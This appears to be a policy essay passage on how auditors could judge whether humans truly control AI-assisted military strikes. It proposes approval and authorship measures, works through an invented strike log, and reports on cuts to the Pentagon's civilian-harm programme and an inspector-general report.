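### Measures of approval and of authorship

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) divides human agency into the power to define goals and the final authority over crucial choices. An auditor can judge an approval by studying what happened between the recommendation and the decision, but has to find out why anyone wanted the strike to judge whether humans set its purpose.

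| Measure | What the auditor hopes to find | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval:** time per decision | Enough time to examine the evidence | Leave the file open and do something else |
| **Approval:** rejection rate | Reviewers who sometimes refuse | Refuse a few targets at random |
| **Approval:** planted errors caught | Reviewers who notice known mistakes | Plant easy errors, or warn the reviewers |
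| **Approval:** information available | Recent evidence from separate sources | Attach files that nobody opens, or that all copy one report |
| **Authorship:** aim recorded in advance | An aim that someone wrote before the software proposed targets | Backdate it, or make it so broad that every target fits |
| **Authorship:** stated reasons | An approver who can explain the strike and what would have stopped it | Rehearse reasons that a language model wrote |
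| **Authorship:** changes of aim | Someone who reconsidered when circumstances changed | Log routine reviews that change nothing |

Rejection rates can mislead even when nobody cheats. A bored reviewer who refuses one target in ten at random may have the same rejection rate as a careful one, but random refusals don't make mistakes any less common among the approved targets.

Planted errors would expose the bored reviewer, who would catch only about one in ten of them, but the auditor needs many to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Catching 180 out of 200 narrows it to between 85% and 94%. The errors must also resemble the software's real mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of those. In live operations, engineers would have to guarantee that a planted target could never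 reach a weapon, even if the reviewer approved it. Exercises are safer, but reviewers may be more alert in an exercise than on a night shift weeks into a war.

A reviewer can quickly test a written aim by checking which of the proposed targets it rules out. "Degrade enemy logistics" rules out no depot, bridge or truck, so it doesn't help a reviewer choose between them. A commander could make aims harder to backdate by sending each one to a separate office as soon as it is written.

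An approver's reasons are harder to check, because even sincere people make up reasons after the event. The auditor should question the approver soon after the strike, away from the screen, and compare the answers with the files the approver opened at the time. To check whether anyone reconsidered the operation's aim, the auditor should start with events that ought to have made someone do so, and find out whether anyone did. Counting changes of aim is nearly useless, since a quiet night may need none.

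These tests require a good log. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose recording the model and its version, the prompts, any rules the system triggered, human interventions and the outcome. The version matters because a supplier's update can change what the software recommends. Nobody has tested their conceptual design, but the list is a sensible start. To judge authorship, an auditor would also need to know the aim, who set it and when, and which targets reviewers refused.

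### One strike log

In this invented example, a commander is trying to force an enemy brigade out of a town. The brigade keeps its ammunition in a warehouse near the railway. After a strike on the warehouse, an auditor assembles the following log from several systems.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 June, 09.00 | Headquarters orders units to "degrade enemy logistics" in the district |
| 9 June, 18.30 | Headquarters learns that the brigade has begun to leave. The commander notes that this is the result she wanted and that units should let it go. Nobody amends the order |
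| 21.15 | Software ranks 60 buildings, with the warehouse seventh, and copies the aim from the order of 3 June |
| 21.40 | An officer opens the file, which contains that afternoon's satellite images and an intercepted call |
| 21.58 | The officer requests a drone pass |
| 22.21 | Drone video shows soldiers loading crates onto army trucks, with no civilians nearby |
| 22.31 | The officer chooses a smaller warhead and approves the strike |
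| 22.50 | A missile destroys the warehouse and the trucks |
| 10 June, 10.00 | The auditor asks what the strike was meant to achieve. The officer replies that the warehouse was on the list and every check was clean |

The strike does very well on the approval measures. The officer spent 51 minutes on it, had evidence from three separate sources and asked for some of it unprompted. Suppose the officer had also refused two of the week's other ten recommendations and caught 18 of 20 planted errors in the last exercise. The software had identified the warehouse correctly, no civilian died, and the attack was probably lawful.

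It fails on authorship. The recorded aim excluded none of the 60 buildings. A check of the dates alone would miss this, because someone recorded the aim six days before the list appeared. The officer could describe the target in detail but could not say what destroying it would achieve. The news at 18.30 should have changed the order but did not. Even the drone pass, the most careful step in the log, supported the wrong decision. The officer took the crates as confirmation that the warehouse was in military use, whereas the commander would have seen soldiers packing up to leave, as she wanted. The missile killed some of them and may have led the others to stay and fight.

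A defender of approval could fairly reply that the officer lacked a piece of information. If the 18.30 message counts under "information available", the strike fails on both sets of measures. A well-designed screen would have shown the message. But target files usually cover whether a building is military and who is nearby, and the message had no bearing on either. Only someone who knew the reason for the strike would have recognised that the message belonged in the file. The headquarters staff are more at fault than the officer, because they knew the purpose had lapsed and left the order in force.

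### What inspectors can check after civilians die

The Pentagon does not publish logs like this, if it keeps them. It has also lost many of the people whose job was to learn from civilian harm. Its 2022 plan to reduce and respond to such harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported in May that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the objectives.

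By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the plan's objectives (the report's text and appendix differ on the number). Officials then proposed eliminating or shrinking much of the programme. Defence Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many parts of the department acted as though he had. The senior committee that ran the plan stopped meeting, staff left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was nearly ready.

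Several of the lost or unfinished pieces would have helped auditors. The database would have let commands record incidents and lessons in a common format. The Army had reopened a school for "red teams", who challenge a plan's assumptions before a strike, but then stopped funding its instructors. The plan also told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use to express certainty, but the inspector general doubted that its steps would achieve this. Without common terms, an auditor comparing two commands can't tell whether "probable" means the same in both.

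Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from nearly 40 people to seven and that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from about ten to one. The cut to Central Command's team came in a war in which, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), US forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

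Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. According to The Intercept (2026), he said the United States had no way to corroborate them. Five days later he told a House committee that only Minab matched a US strike, and that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports, which would be a quick review even for a full team.

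Officials and lawmakers disagree about how far the Pentagon has broken the law. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy saw no need for a compliance plan, because the department had appointed the official the law calls for and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also gives them duties to carry out. The Intercept reports that ten Democratic lawmakers told Hegseth in July that his cuts had left the department unable to comply, and that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash". The inspectors finished most of their work in September 2025, before the war with Iran, so they did not assess how the cuts affected the war.

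Even a small team could audit a large war by sampling, if it had access to the logs. If it picked 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and found no failure of control, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1%, or about 130, involved one. If each of the centre's seven remaining staff reviewed one target a day, they would finish in about two months.

### What secrecy prevents

The inspector general's own staff ran into this problem when policy officials refused to let them observe a meeting of the plan's senior committee or use the software that tracked the plan's progress. The Joint Staff said it had checked the commands' claims against documents, but the inspectors couldn't confirm this without the software. Outsiders are much less likely to see a targeting log.

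Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers, not from governments. By comparing satellite images, identifying missile fragments and interviewing survivors, outsiders can often show that a strike hit the wrong place. They can seldom show whether anyone was in control of it, because they can't normally see which targets reviewers refused, the threshold for a recommendation or the commander's written aim. Military auditors may have a similar difficulty with suppliers. Wei and Shu warn that if only the company can see how its model works, the user may be unable to reconstruct why an output was suppressed or altered.

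Some of this secrecy is justified. If the Pentagon published the planted errors that its reviewers miss, an enemy would learn how to disguise a launcher or make a school look like one. But it could publish the median review time, the share of planted errors caught and the number of harmful incidents that involved AI without identifying any targets. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the rest. On 11 May the DoD Inspector General announced an evaluation of the joint targeting cycle at Southern Command, which covers Central and South America. Its inspectors could ask to see the written aim of each strike, and ask when it was written and who could still have changed it before the missile was launched.
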